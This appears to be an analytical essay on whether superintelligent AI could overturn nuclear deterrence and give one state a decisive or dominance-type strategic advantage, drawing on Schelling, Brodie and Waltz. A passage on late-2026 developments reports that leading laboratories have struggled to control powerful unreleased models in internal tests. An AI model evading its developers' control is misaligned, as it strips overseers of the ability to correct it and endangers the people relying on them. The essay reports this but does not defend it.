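# Deterrence or dominance? AI and nuclear weapons as sources of strategic advantage

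## Nuclear deterrence and the prospect of superhuman AI

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. It became the centre of American and Soviet military policy during the Cold War, and it still governs relations among the states that own nuclear weapons. To deter an attack, a state needs only enough weapons, in safe enough places, that no attacker could expect to escape terrible damage in return. It does not need to be able to win a war or protect its own cities.

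Some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers expect that machines able to outperform humans at almost all intellectual work would give the state that owned them a different kind of advantage. The state might locate and destroy a rival's weapons, or outgrow the rival so far that its weapons hardly mattered. The economist Thomas Schelling had earlier distinguished the power to hurt an opponent from the power to take something by force. Similarly, a state with a *deterrence-type advantage* can ensure that a rival would lose more than it gained by attacking, but cannot defeat or control that rival. A state with a *dominance-type advantage* can impose an outcome on a rival that cannot do comparable harm in return.

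### The parts of a nuclear arsenal

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, estimated that the nine nuclear-armed states held 12,187 warheads in January 2026, about 9,745 of them in military stockpiles for potential use. The United States and Russia held almost 86 per cent of the total. China had about 620 warheads, some 20 more than a year earlier. These figures are rougher than they used to be because New START, the treaty under which the United States and Russia declared their deployed long-range forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

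Whether a nuclear warhead would survive an attack depends largely on what carries it. Silos are hardened underground tubes, each built to hold one long-range missile. The United States keeps 400 Minuteman III missiles in 450 silos in Wyoming, Montana and North Dakota, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). An enemy can learn exactly where a silo is, so the missile's safety depends on how well the silo is hardened, how many silos there are, and the chance that the crew will fire before the incoming warheads land.

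Submarines rely on concealment. The US Navy has 14 that carry nuclear missiles. About 12 are operational at a time, carrying around 1,000 warheads in total, or about 80 each if spread evenly. An attacker who destroyed every American silo and bomber and sank 11 of the 12 operational submarines would still face the warheads on the last one. This is why an official US review, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, ranks submarines as the most survivable part of the force.

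Mobile launchers are large trucks that carry missiles along roads and can park in tunnels or under netting. Russia and China use them, but the United States does not, because American officials judged that the public would not accept nuclear missiles on the highways, as Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, told the 80,000 Hours podcast. Bombers are the oldest carrier and the easiest to destroy on the ground, but a government can fly them forward in a crisis as a visible warning. The United States had 65 nuclear-capable bombers in January 2026, by Kristensen and Korda's count.

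The American "triad" of silos, submarines and bombers dates from the early 1960s. It arose because each of the armed services wanted a share of the arsenal, and the Pentagon only later argued that three kinds of launcher would be harder to defeat than one. Britain, by contrast, relies on submarines alone.

A *first strike* is a nuclear attack that opens a nuclear exchange, and a *second strike* is the victim's retaliation with its surviving weapons. A state has *second-strike capability* if its forces could absorb an attack and still inflict unacceptable damage. An attacker may target cities and industry (*countervalue* targeting) or the rival's nuclear forces (*counterforce* targeting). A counterforce attack that leaves the victim unable to retaliate seriously is a *disarming strike*. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, points out that such a strike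 could begin and end a war between great powers within hours. *Damage limitation* means attacking a rival's weapons to reduce retaliation that the attacker expects but cannot entirely prevent.

In his speech *Mutual Deterrence*, the US defence secretary Robert McNamara (1967) reserved the term "first-strike capability" for the ability to eliminate the other side's second-strike forces, because the term could otherwise describe any nuclear state that can fire first. He argued that neither superpower had this capability.

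When two rivals each have a second-strike capability, each can devastate the other even after a first strike. This condition is called *mutual vulnerability*, or more famously, mutual assured destruction.

### How mutual vulnerability arose

The Yale strategist Bernard Brodie set out the idea of nuclear deterrence in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb. In *Implications for Military Policy*, he argued that the American military establishment had until then existed mainly to win wars, but that "[f]rom now on its chief purpose must be to avert them" (Brodie, 1946). He reasoned that an aggressor who must expect retaliation would suffer more destruction than any defeated country in history, even if it won, and that no victory is worth that much destruction. Retaliation need not be certain to deter an aggressor; a good chance of it, or the belief that there is a good chance, is enough.

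Brodie did not think that the bomb alone would keep the peace. A state that could use it without fear of nuclear retaliation would find aggression more attractive than before, so he thought the first task of American policy was to guarantee that the United States could retaliate. The prediction that the American monopoly would be short-lived proved right when the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. But the two countries remained far from equal for more than a decade after that, and American planners kept asking whether the United States could come out ahead.

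From the mid-1950s, a small and very secret group, the Net Evaluation Subcommittee of the National Security Council, estimated each year what a nuclear war would do to both sides. Summaries of its reports from 1957 to 1963 appear in the National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014). The 1957 report covered four hypothetical Soviet attacks in 1960. It estimated that 46 million Americans would die even if air defences were ready, and 85 million if they were not. American bombers that escaped the attack would then leave the Soviet Union unable to deliver any more nuclear weapons against the United States. The next year's study put the American dead at 50 million and the dead in the Soviet bloc and China at 196 million within a month, but its analysts still concluded that the balance of strength would lie with the United States.

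Missiles undermined that confidence. In 1959 the subcommittee's staff told President Eisenhower that the prospect of prevailing would become questionable in the early 1960s, once the Soviet Union had long-range missiles on land or in submarines. The analysts behind a Pentagon study of December 1960, summarised in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, lacked high confidence that counterforce attacks could keep damage to the United States at an acceptable level, even if the United States struck first. They judged that both superpowers should be able to keep a retaliatory force that the other side could not neutralise "without a major technological breakthrough".

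President Kennedy came to the same view gradually. In December 1962, in a conversation included in the National Security Archive's *Meeting on the Defense Budget*, he remarked that an American first strike would still bring back "an inordinate amount of damage", since Soviet missiles might be in hardened sites or on submarines. That year's subcommittee report still found that the United States would fare better than the Soviet Union. The 1963 report found no advantage for either side, even if the United States fired first, and Kennedy concluded that the two countries had reached a "nuclear stalemate".

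All of these studies projected the ruin of both countries. What changed between 1962 and 1963 was how willing American officials were to call such an outcome a win, and not, in any sudden way, the forces themselves. The earlier report described a war in 1965 and the later one covered wars from 1964 to 1968, so the periods overlap, and part of the difference between the reports probably comes from the analysts' assumptions.

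By 1967 the United States had 1,000 underground Minuteman launchers, 41 submarines with 656 launchers, and about 600 long-range bombers. Its forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, and McNamara calculated that 400 of them would destroy a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. The Soviet Union could also devastate the United States, but McNamara said the Soviets would not be able to acquire a first-strike capability because Washington would add whatever forces were needed to prevent it. The stalemate has therefore depended on continual upkeep by both sides ever since.

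For the comparison with AI, the most important consequence of nuclear weapons is that they limit what a strong state can do to a much weaker nuclear-armed one. The American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, and American conventional forces are far superior, yet Washington has only limited leverage over Moscow on matters that Russian leaders care about enough to risk nuclear escalation. Winter-Levy, who gave 80,000 Hours this example, cautioned that nuclear deterrence does not end coercion or rule out war. It sets an upper limit, which a state reaches when it threatens a nuclear-armed rival's territory or the survival of its government.

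### Superintelligence and the widening lead

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including science, engineering, strategy and persuasion. The argument that it might arrive abruptly goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who observed in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual task. A machine better than people at every intellectual task would therefore be better at designing machines, its successor would be better still, and this could continue until humans were far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion. The present-day version of the argument starts at an earlier stage, with *automated AI research*, in which AI systems write the code, run the experiments and propose the ideas used to build the next systems.

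Automated research might turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose that one laboratory is six months ahead of another when its systems begin to do research at ten times the pace its staff had managed. When the follower reaches the same point six months later, it is still only six months behind on the calendar, but the leader has since made what would once have been five years of progress.

The tenfold figure is only an illustration, and the example depends heavily on it. Experiments need computer chips, and researchers who think faster do not thereby get more of them. In the survey *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Govind Pimpale writes that early writers expected a program that could rewrite itself without a long training process, and so pass from human level to far beyond it in hours or weeks. Today's systems need lengthy training, which suggests that the same progress would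 take months to years, with several projects advancing at once and none of them far ahead. That is a good reason to doubt an overnight takeover. It is less reassuring about progress over many months, since a head start of only six months is enough to harm the follower in the example above.

A country that leads in AI research must also put the technology to use before it gains a strategic advantage. An article from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's finding that general technologies such as electricity took years or decades to spread through an economy, and that a country's skill at absorbing them often mattered more than inventing them first. The atomic bomb did not have to spread in this way, because one aircraft could deliver its effect. If superintelligence led quickly to a specific weapon, the comparison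 with 1945 would be close, but if its benefits came mainly through factories and institutions, rivals would have longer to react.

By December 2026, automated research is no longer a remote prospect. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, was produced with AI in November 2026. Terence Tao and other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, had already accepted in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026) that AI can solve major problems, though they objected to how the race to solve them is affecting mathematics. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that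 Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to control them in internal tests. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) quotes a July warning from leading technologists that "they could be close to automating AI research".

### Decisive strategic advantage

The standard term for the most extreme result of such a lead is *decisive strategic advantage*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced it in *Superintelligence* (2014) to mean a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Bostrom asked whether one AI project could get so far ahead that it might form a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-maker at the top, and he distinguished having such an advantage from being willing to use it. In discussions of rival states, the term has come to mean a lead large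 enough for its holder to achieve its aims against any rival or coalition.

Pimpale prefers a narrower test, under which an actor has the advantage if it could stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own, and would plausibly be willing to do so. Because of the second condition, a plague that killed almost everyone would not give any democracy a usable advantage, though it might give a terrorist group what it wanted.

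In *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant proposed a historical precedent: the Spanish conquests in sixteenth-century America, where a few hundred men with better technology brought down two empires. Others replied that the Spaniards also had many local allies and, by accident, epidemic disease. A more important difference here is that the Aztecs had no means of destroying Seville, whereas a modern state with an equally lopsided lead over China or Russia would have to deal with several hundred or several thousand warheads before it could conquer either country.

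A state therefore cannot gain a decisive strategic advantage over a rival without ending their mutual vulnerability. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who has written on the subject with Winter-Levy, told 80,000 Hours of three ways to end it: destroying all of the rival's nuclear weapons at once, disabling the command and communication networks its leaders would use to order retaliation, or building missile defences good enough that the state no longer feared retaliation. AI might help with each. It might equally help the defender hide submarines, build decoys and harden networks, as the Modern War Institute article argues, and the weaker state would then be safer than before.

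For some sixty years, a secure nuclear force has protected its owner even against a far richer and better-armed opponent. The central question is whether superhuman AI would strengthen that protection, leave it unchanged, or remove it.

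## The power to hurt and the power to take

Schelling set out the distinction behind the two types of advantage in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his book *Arms and Influence* (1966). A country with enough military force, he wrote, does not have to bargain. It can use what he called brute force to occupy territory, expel an invader or disarm an army, whatever the other side wants. A country can also use force to hurt people and destroy what they value. This gains the attacker nothing directly, so it is useful only if the victims change their behaviour to avoid more of it.

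### How the two powers work

The amount of brute force a country needs depends on the enemy strength it has to overcome, whereas the power to hurt works only through the enemy's hopes and fears. To use the power to hurt, a country must know what the enemy treasures, and the enemy must understand which conduct will bring the punishment and which will avert it, because a victim who expects to die either way has no reason to comply.

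Brute force works when a country uses it, while a threat works best when nobody has to carry it out. Schelling's example is the American capture of Mexico City in 1847. The Mexican government had already seen American guns pound Veracruz, so the United States traded the city for everything it wanted from the war with little further violence. Biddle points out in *Coercion Theory*, which introduces military officers to Schelling's ideas, that a kidnapper who kills the hostage has nothing left to trade.

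For nuclear rivals, the most important difference between military strength and the capacity to inflict pain is that only opposing strengths can cancel each other. Two equally strong armies can each stop the other from advancing, but two countries that can burn each other's cities cannot use that ability to shield their own. Schelling noted, however, that a country expecting heavy retaliation will be less willing to carry out its threats, and its enemy will find them harder to believe. The rival's arsenal therefore weakens the threat, but it does not reduce the damage an attack would do.

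The same weapon can be used for brute force or for coercion, depending on the aim. In Schelling's account, killing Comanches to clear them off the land was brute force, and raiding their villages to make the survivors behave was coercion. The German offensive at Verdun in 1916 was brute force if its aim was to use up French infantry, and coercion if its aim was to make the deaths of so many sons unbearable to France. The classification can also depend on whose decision the attacker is trying to influence. German bombs in 1940 were meant to terrify Londoners, but Churchill was not going to surrender over a few casualties, and for him the bombs mainly disrupted transport and work.

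### Victory as the price of admission

For most of history, an army had to win before it could hurt the enemy nation on a decisive scale. Schelling cites the Greek soldier Xenophon, who fought in Asia Minor under a Persian commander. After his troops dispersed the defenders, the commander burned their villages and sent prisoners into the hills to warn the remaining inhabitants that their homes and crops would be next. Military victory, Schelling wrote, "was but the price of admission", and the reward came from the threat that followed.

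The same order held in the First World War. The Allies could not inflict decisive suffering on German civilians until they had beaten the German army, and the Germans could not reach the mass of French civilians until they had broken through the French lines, so an army that held its front also protected the people behind it. Aircraft and rockets began to get past the front in the Second World War, but they carried too little explosive to settle the war in Europe. The German V-2 rocket could hit London, but Germany had no warhead that did enough damage to justify the effort.

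Nuclear weapons let a country devastate another within hours without first defeating its armed forces, so even the side losing a war could do this to the side winning it. Schelling thought this was what made them new, rather than the number of people they could kill. By August 1945 Japan was defenceless, and he thought the United States could probably have exterminated its population without them, through bombing, blockade, invasion and disease, if it had had a reason to and had kept at it for long enough.

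Russia can deter the United States, a far richer opponent, because it could hurt the United States badly even after losing a war.

Much of the argument about AI depends on a condition that Schelling attached, which is that both sides must be able to retaliate after a surprise attack. Two gunfighters in a Western town can each kill the other, but in a gunfight only the slower one dies. Mutual vulnerability differs from a gunfight only because both sides have this ability, called second-strike capability. If one country can destroy another's nuclear weapons, or the machines that carry them, in a surprise attack, the weapons are ideal for starting a war because they can remove the victim's means of shooting back. Anyone who predicts that AI will find hidden submarines or disable a rival's command network is in effect predicting that a first strike could once again prevent retaliation.

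### What force cannot get without help

Brute force can accomplish only what requires no collaboration from its target. Schelling illustrated this with unarmed combat. A policeman can stun a man or break his bones, but to get him to jail without carrying him, he uses a "come-along" hold, which hurts until the man starts to walk. Similarly, a conqueror can drive people out, fence them off, disarm them or kill them by force alone. To make them run a factory or obey a new law, the conqueror must threaten or reward them, and they can still refuse.

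In *Blood and robots*, Gartzke (2019) illustrates the same distinction with a mugging. A mugger who demands money is coercing the victim, who decides whether to hand it over, even if the mugger has already injured them. A mugger who knocks the victim unconscious and goes through their pockets is engaged in conquest. Gartzke, a political scientist who studies how automation changes war, infers that states can take land and goods outright but can get another state to change a policy only by coercing it.

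Coercion comes in two forms, which Schelling separated in his next chapter, *The Art of Commitment*. Deterrence is a threat meant to keep someone from starting something. He coined the word *compellence* for a threat meant to make someone do something. A driver who parks across a road deters others from driving through, since any collision would be their decision. To make a parked car move by threatening to ram it, a driver has to go so fast that only the person in the parked car can prevent the crash.

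Compellence is harder than deterrence for several reasons. It needs a deadline, because otherwise the victim can keep putting off compliance. The demand is also usually vaguer, since "go back" leaves open how far, while "stop where you are" is clear. A country told to withdraw a mile also needs assurance that it won't then be told to withdraw a second, which is difficult to give in advance. Biddle reports that the political scientist Alexander Downes reviewed five empirical studies and concluded that compellence succeeds only about 35 per cent of the time. Such counts probably miss cases in which a government quietly gives way before any public threat, so the true rate may be higher.

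Nuclear weapons suit deterrence much better than compellence. A state can threaten destruction far out of proportion to what it is protecting, because if the threat works it never has to act. A threat to use nuclear weapons unless a rival meets a demand is much less believable, because the state making it would have to start the catastrophe itself. A secure arsenal therefore helps its owner deter rivals but gives it little other strategic advantage. States that fear a rival's superintelligence mostly fear that the rival could compel them, or take what it wanted without their cooperation.

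### Three tests for an advantage

Schelling did not propose a checklist, but his contrasts suggest three questions to ask of any new capability:

- Does it cancel the rival's equivalent, as one army can cancel another?
- Does it work without the rival's consent?
- Does it leave its holder exposed to serious harm in return?

An advantage is of the dominance type if the state that holds it can hurt a rival without being exposed to harm in return. Such a state can usually extract what it wants even when it needs the rival's cooperation, as Nazi Germany did with Denmark. Needing the rival's consent limits what the state can be sure of getting, because even a helpless victim can refuse. If the rival has nuclear weapons, the state can escape exposure only by cancelling the rival's power to hurt it.

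| Capability | Cancels the rival's equivalent? | Works without the rival's consent? | Leaves the holder exposed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear bomb | No, unless it destroys the rival's weapons before launch | Only for destruction; the rival decides whether to concede anything | Yes, if the rival has second-strike capability |
| Missile shield | Yes, for every missile it stops | Yes | Only to the warheads that get through |
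| AI cyber weapon | No, if it shuts down power grids; yes, if it stops the rival from ordering an attack | Yes for disabling things, no for winning concessions | Yes, unless it prevents retaliation |
| AI-led growth | It can outweigh armies and industry, but not warheads that would survive an attack | Yes for the growth, no for political demands | Yes, until the wealth buys a working defence |
| AI persuasion | No; both sides can persuade at once | No; it works by producing consent | Yes, unless it sways those who control the weapons |

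The shield is the only entry whose sole purpose is to cancel an opponent's weapons. It takes nothing from anyone by itself, but it would make its owner's bombs far more useful, because the owner could threaten to use them without expecting much retaliation. Persuasion fits Schelling's scheme poorly because it tries to make a rival government stop wanting to refuse, whereas a threat makes refusing worse for that government.

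None of the five capabilities gives its holder a clear dominance-type advantage on its own, with the possible exceptions of a near-perfect shield and a cyber weapon that reliably prevents retaliation. AI could still provide one through superintelligence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a proposal for how governments should handle the technology, describes it as a way to speed up all later military innovation. A state that had superintelligence might build the shield, the cyber weapon and a method of tracking submarines in the same few years, and together they might remove its vulnerability to retaliation even if no one of them could do so alone.

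Most AI capabilities can also serve either of Schelling's purposes, so the tests have to apply to a particular use against a particular rival, not to a system as a whole. A swarm of armed drones is brute force when it destroys a column of tanks and coercion when it circles a city as a warning. An attacker can use a program that finds flaws in software to shut off a hospital's electricity to frighten a government, or to disable a radar so that bombers get through.

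Schelling remarked that the threat of a collision does not work against an unmanned vehicle, because there is nobody inside to be afraid. An army of robots cannot be frightened either, so an opponent must destroy it or go around it and threaten its owners.

Gartzke doubts that destroying an opponent's robots would settle much, because a state that has lost them all can still refuse to give in. Weeks of bombing in 1991 wrecked many of Saddam Hussein's palaces but did not make him leave Kuwait. Gartzke therefore expects the winner of a war between machines to seize or destroy the loser's factories, or else to attack its civilians, since only human losses would force a determined opponent to yield. Two nuclear powers can already strike each other's civilians, so a state that won the war between machines would still face the threat of retaliation that protected its rival before.

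### Whether machines could replace collaboration

The come-along hold suggests a natural limit on what any conqueror can gain. A conquered industrial country is of little use if its people will not work. For much of the twentieth century, many scholars believed that nationalism had made such conquests worthless, because strikes, sabotage and armed resistance would use up whatever the occupier hoped to extract.

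Liberman (1996), in *Does Conquest Pay?*, challenged this view. He examined the German occupations of both world wars, the Allied occupation of the Ruhr in the 1920s, Japan's empire and the Soviet hold on Eastern Europe, and concluded that ruthless invaders can repress opposition and compel an industrial society to collaborate. Schelling's limit still applied to these conquerors, who used the power to hurt on people who could no longer fight back, much as Xenophon's commander had. Liberman argued that modern economies could make this easier, since few city workers grow their own food and an occupier can tell them to work or starve. He also expected computerised records, video cameras and other surveillance tools to help an occupier more than they helped the resistance.

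Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, accepted that resistance is less certain than scholars had assumed but found two weaknesses in the evidence. Liberman could study only countries that an invader had occupied, and these may have been the ones least inclined to resist. Britain in 1940 is not in the sample because Germany never occupied it. The only case after 1945, the Soviet empire, also looks like a poor investment. In 1988 a report estimating the subsidy to the East European allies at $17 billion a year shocked the Soviet premier.

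Brooks added that knowledge-based economies are harder to loot than farms or steelworks. Skilled people can flee most easily, machines lose much of their value without the staff who know how to run them, and investors will not risk money on new ideas where an invader might confiscate the proceeds. These objections seem stronger than Liberman's reply when applied to the economies of the 1990s, but they all assume that a country's most valuable asset is its people.

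Advanced AI could weaken that assumption in two ways. The first, which Gartzke discusses, is by replacing some of the soldiers an occupier needs. Suppressing a population takes large numbers of soldiers, and heavy bombers and submarines are little use against crowds. Gartzke thinks the expense of this is one reason European colonialism ended. Ground robots could patrol streets for much less than soldiers cost, so he suggests that automation might make occupation attractive again, especially where the occupier wants natural resources.

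*AGI and war*, a short post on the online forum LessWrong, considers how artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the work people do, would change the incentives for conquest. Today most of the value of production goes to human workers, so a country that killed or expelled its neighbours would destroy what it wanted, and trade is the better choice. If machines could do the work, human labour would be worth little, and most of the value would lie in land, minerals and other property, which a conqueror could use without the conquered people's cooperation. The post concludes that a state could then profit from taking a neighbour's territory and replacing its population with copies of its own AI systems.

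It is reasonable to infer from these two arguments together that AI would increase what brute force can achieve without any collaboration. Every occupier Liberman studied had to keep at least some of the population alive and working in order to profit, which gave the conquered people a little protection. Machines that could run the mines and power stations would remove that protection.

The inference is far from established. *AGI and war* is a sketch without data, and it depends on machines replacing human workers almost completely, even in an occupied country where saboteurs know the terrain. The losses from a conflict might also deter a state that could win it. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney notes that a confrontation might divert resources from explosive growth at home and sacrifice the gains from trade.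 *AGI and war* answers that trade need not shrink, because the AI systems on the captured land would be trading partners too. That may hold in a fully automated economy, but it is much less plausible during the transition, when a government would have to decide whether to attack.

Even if the inference is right, robot labour would make territory more valuable to a conqueror without making it easier to conquer. Liberman's calculations excluded the cost of winning the war and any penalties that other states might impose, and he accepted that conquest usually does not pay once these are included. Against a nuclear power, the main obstacle is retaliation. The United States would have to survive Russia's warheads before it could profit from automating Siberia's mines. Robot labour therefore increases the risk of conquest mainly for states without nuclear weapons and for nuclear powers that have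 lost their ability to retaliate.

The need for collaboration may in one respect restrain a leading AI power less than it restrained earlier conquerors. Liberman's occupiers wanted output, which people had to produce. A state trying to preserve a lead in AI might mostly want its rivals to stop doing things, such as building data centres or keeping missiles. It could try to destroy the data centres and missiles itself, and Schelling lists disarming an enemy among the things that brute force can do unaided.

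### Two ways of dividing dominance

"Dominance" covers a wide range of outcomes, and two recent proposals divide that range at different points. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "subnuclear dominance" from a "strategic monopoly". A state with subnuclear dominance can project power widely and subdue its adversaries without disturbing nuclear deterrence, for example with a cyber weapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, or advanced drones. A strategic monopoly overturns the nuclear balance and leaves rivals subject to the holder's will. It might come from sensors that reveal submarines by making the ocean transparent, AI that pinpoints every mobile launcher, or a missile defence that prevents any retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues, too, compare a state that alone possessed superintelligence to the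 Conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

Only the strategic monopoly is a dominance-type advantage, because under subnuclear dominance the rival can still do comparable harm. A cyber attack that shut down a country's water, electricity and food distribution could kill a very large number of people, and a government that expected such an attack might threaten to answer it with nuclear weapons. An attacker would have to keep the damage below the level that would make that threat believable. Subnuclear dominance would therefore be most useful in disputes that the rival did not consider vital, and against countries with no nuclear weapons.

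*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper arguing that a race to superintelligence would defeat its own purpose, similarly holds that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage over a nuclear power only if it undermined that power's ability to threaten retaliation credibly. A state could meet this condition without destroying every enemy warhead. If its defences and counterforce weapons became good enough that retaliation would do it little harm, while its own reply would annihilate the rival, the rival's leaders might not dare to retaliate. This matches Schelling's qualification that the pain an enemy can inflict may take away the will to use one's own power to hurt, though not the power itself.

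Delaney distinguishes two kinds of dominance. A state with a *decisive* strategic advantage has a negligible chance of failing to achieve its objectives against any adversary. A state with an *overwhelming* strategic advantage can achieve them with negligible losses. The difference matters because a government certain of victory might still prefer not to fight. If the United States could defeat China but had not disabled all of China's nuclear weapons, American cities would still be at some risk. Similarly, American planners in the late 1950s expected to come out ahead of the Soviet Union, but with tens of millions of Americans dead.

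Delaney lists several reasons why superintelligence might not close the gap. A country can keep its nuclear command systems physically disconnected from outside networks, which makes a disabling cyber attack much harder. More exotic methods, such as tiny drones that set off small explosions to jam missile launchers, would be unlikely to work everywhere at once. Dozens of warheads might survive, and the victim would probably launch them.

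An advantage that leaves the rival able to retaliate on that scale is hard to classify under either scheme. A rival that lost its government and its independence would have suffered more than the winner, which would fit Delaney's definition of a decisive advantage. But a winner that had lost thirty cities could hardly claim a strategic monopoly, and its leaders would have had good reason not to start the war.

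## Why nuclear weapons produced stalemate instead of conquest

Since the 1960s, no state has held a dominance-type advantage over a rival with a secure nuclear force. Brodie sketched the usual explanation in 1946, and the political scientist Kenneth Waltz gave it its most confident form in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981). Waltz argued that the slow spread of nuclear weapons to more countries would make wars between them less likely, so he had to explain what keeps nuclear powers from attacking each other.

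Scholars call the shift from defending borders to deterring attack the *nuclear revolution*. In *Rethinking the "Nuclear Revolution"*, Walt credits Schelling and several others with helping to refine the idea. The argument depends on six conditions. Waltz listed the first three as requirements for a deterrent force, and the other three explain why such a force prevents conquest.

1. Enough of the force survives a first strike to retaliate.
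2. The force can survive without firing early on what may be a false alarm.
3. Nobody can fire the weapons by accident or without authority.
4. The size and quality of the two forces matter little, because missiles do not have to fight other missiles.
5. Each government can easily foresee how much damage it might suffer.
6. A state that tries for a large gain risks its own ruin, so conquest does not pay.

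### Forces that survive and stay under control

For deterrence, Waltz required only that part of a state's nuclear force *appear* able to survive an attack and retaliate. To be sure of disarming a rival, an attacker must know how many warheads the rival has, where each one is, and that none will move or take off before the attack arrives. Warheads are small enough to hide, and Waltz suggested that a poor country could deploy ten real weapons and ten dummies and let its enemies guess at a higher number. When the United States considered bombing the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, its Tactical Air Command promised to destroy 90 per cent of them but would not guarantee the rest.

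Waltz applied the same reasoning to China. In 1979 an analyst writing as Justin Galen doubted that China could deter the Soviet Union, because China's missiles were unreliable, its 80 bombers were obsolete, and Soviet intelligence had almost certainly found nearly all of these weapons. Waltz thought Soviet leaders would take very little comfort in this, because a few surviving missiles might hit some of the ten largest Soviet cities, which contained a quarter of the country's industrial capacity.

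In 1946 Brodie described what a survivable nuclear force would look like. He wanted the bombs and their carriers spread across many large reservations, underground where possible, with their own communications. He also pointed out that nobody can plot a fleet at sea on a map. The first American missile submarine went on patrol in 1960.

If a country's nuclear forces can survive only by launching before enemy warheads land, its commanders have a few minutes to decide whether a warning is real. Its rival must then worry about a mistaken launch, which is a reason to strike first. Waltz described the general problem as a mutual vulnerability of *forces*, in which two countries can each destroy the other's weapons in a surprise attack, so each may attack merely out of fear that the other will. Mutual vulnerability in the usual sense means that both countries' cities are exposed but their weapons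 are safe.

Brodie and Waltz nevertheless thought that the possibility of an early launch helped to deter an attack, because Soviet planners could not be sure that American missiles would still be in their silos when Soviet warheads arrived. This is consistent with the requirement as long as the force would survive without launching early. If it had to launch early to survive, a false alarm would be dangerous to everyone.

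Deterrence works by influencing what governments choose to do, so it cannot prevent a launch that no government chose. Some measures that help weapons survive also make them harder to control. Brodie wanted the commander of the retaliatory force to be able to act without orders once atomic bombs were certain to be hitting the country, in case the supreme command was dead. But that commander might also be able to start a war. Waltz thought small arsenals largely avoided this problem, because their owners had few weapons to watch and would not want to suffer retaliation for an accident.

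### Weapons that do not fight their like

In 1906 the British launched HMS *Dreadnought*, whose guns had more range and firepower than those of any earlier battleship, and made every older battleship obsolete. Battleships fight other battleships, so a better one on one side reduces the value of those on the other. Missiles don't fight other missiles, so American missiles could still reach Moscow even as Soviet missiles improved. Waltz quotes Brodie: "Weapons that do not have to fight their like do not become useless" when newer and better types appear. Missiles do have to survive an attack by other missiles, but Waltz considered this a much simpler problem.

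A larger force adds little once a state has enough warheads to deter an attack. In 1981 the United States had about ten thousand strategic warheads to the Soviet Union's six thousand, and Waltz thought this made the Americans no safer than a different ratio would have. He cited an estimate that even the best-timed Soviet attack of the mid-1980s would leave the United States with about 6,400 warheads. The thousand or so warheads on six missile submarines could destroy about three-quarters of Soviet industrial targets.

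Brodie's position in 1946 was slightly more cautious. He expected a lead in aircraft or rockets to give a state a large advantage in using the bomb, but only until its rival also reached a certain level. After that, further progress might matter little.

Waltz argued that new technology would not upset the balance, with the explicit exception of a breakthrough in anti-ballistic missile (ABM) defence, meaning weapons that shoot down missiles in flight. Missiles would then have to get past defences, and the side with more or better missiles might again have a decisive advantage, as it did with battleships.

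In his later essay *The Development of Nuclear Strategy*, Brodie doubted that Safeguard, the American ABM system of the 1970s, was a breakthrough. The Soviet Union could have toughened its warheads against the interceptors' X-rays, put more warheads on each missile, made them swerve, or switched to cruise missiles that Safeguard's radar could not handle. He had made a similar objection to a proposal by some planners in the 1940s to rebuild American cities as long strips so that one bomb would destroy less, which some of them estimated would cost $300 billion. Brodie calculated that if a city three miles square became a strip nine miles long and one mile wide, the attacker would need three bombs instead of one, and two more bombs would cost almost nothing by comparison.

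The exception has stayed hypothetical largely because attacking has been much cheaper than defending. Physics does not guarantee that this will continue, and a defence that cost less than the warheads it stopped would reverse the argument.

### Foreseeable ruin

Leaders often start conventional wars on an optimistic guess that they will win. In 1914 Germany and France both hoped to win, although each believed their forces were evenly matched. Japan's plan in 1941 needed Germany to defeat the Soviet Union and the Americans to lose the will to fight. Waltz pointed out that leaders can easily be optimistic about such wars because defeat seems distant and the damage limited.

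A government deciding whether to attack a nuclear power does not need a close estimate of the two forces. Waltz's rule of thumb was that an enemy can severely damage at least one city for each warhead it can deliver. A government will make the same decision whether it expects to lose two cities or ten, so even large errors in the estimate hardly matter.

Waltz also wrote that states hold back because they cannot know how much damage they would suffer, and he criticised McNamara for trying to calculate what share of the Soviet population the United States had to threaten. This is compatible with the claim that damage is easy to foresee, because leaders can easily see that their losses might be total but cannot ensure that those losses would be small.

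A Hoover Institution essay objects that the 1946 book containing Brodie's argument drew permanent conclusions from the bombing of two flimsy, unprepared cities, although a bomb of that size might do little damage to a hardened target. This criticism is reasonable for the early bombs but much weaker for the later arsenals Waltz described. He thought a few hundred warheads could by then destroy either superpower as a functioning society, whatever shelters it had built.

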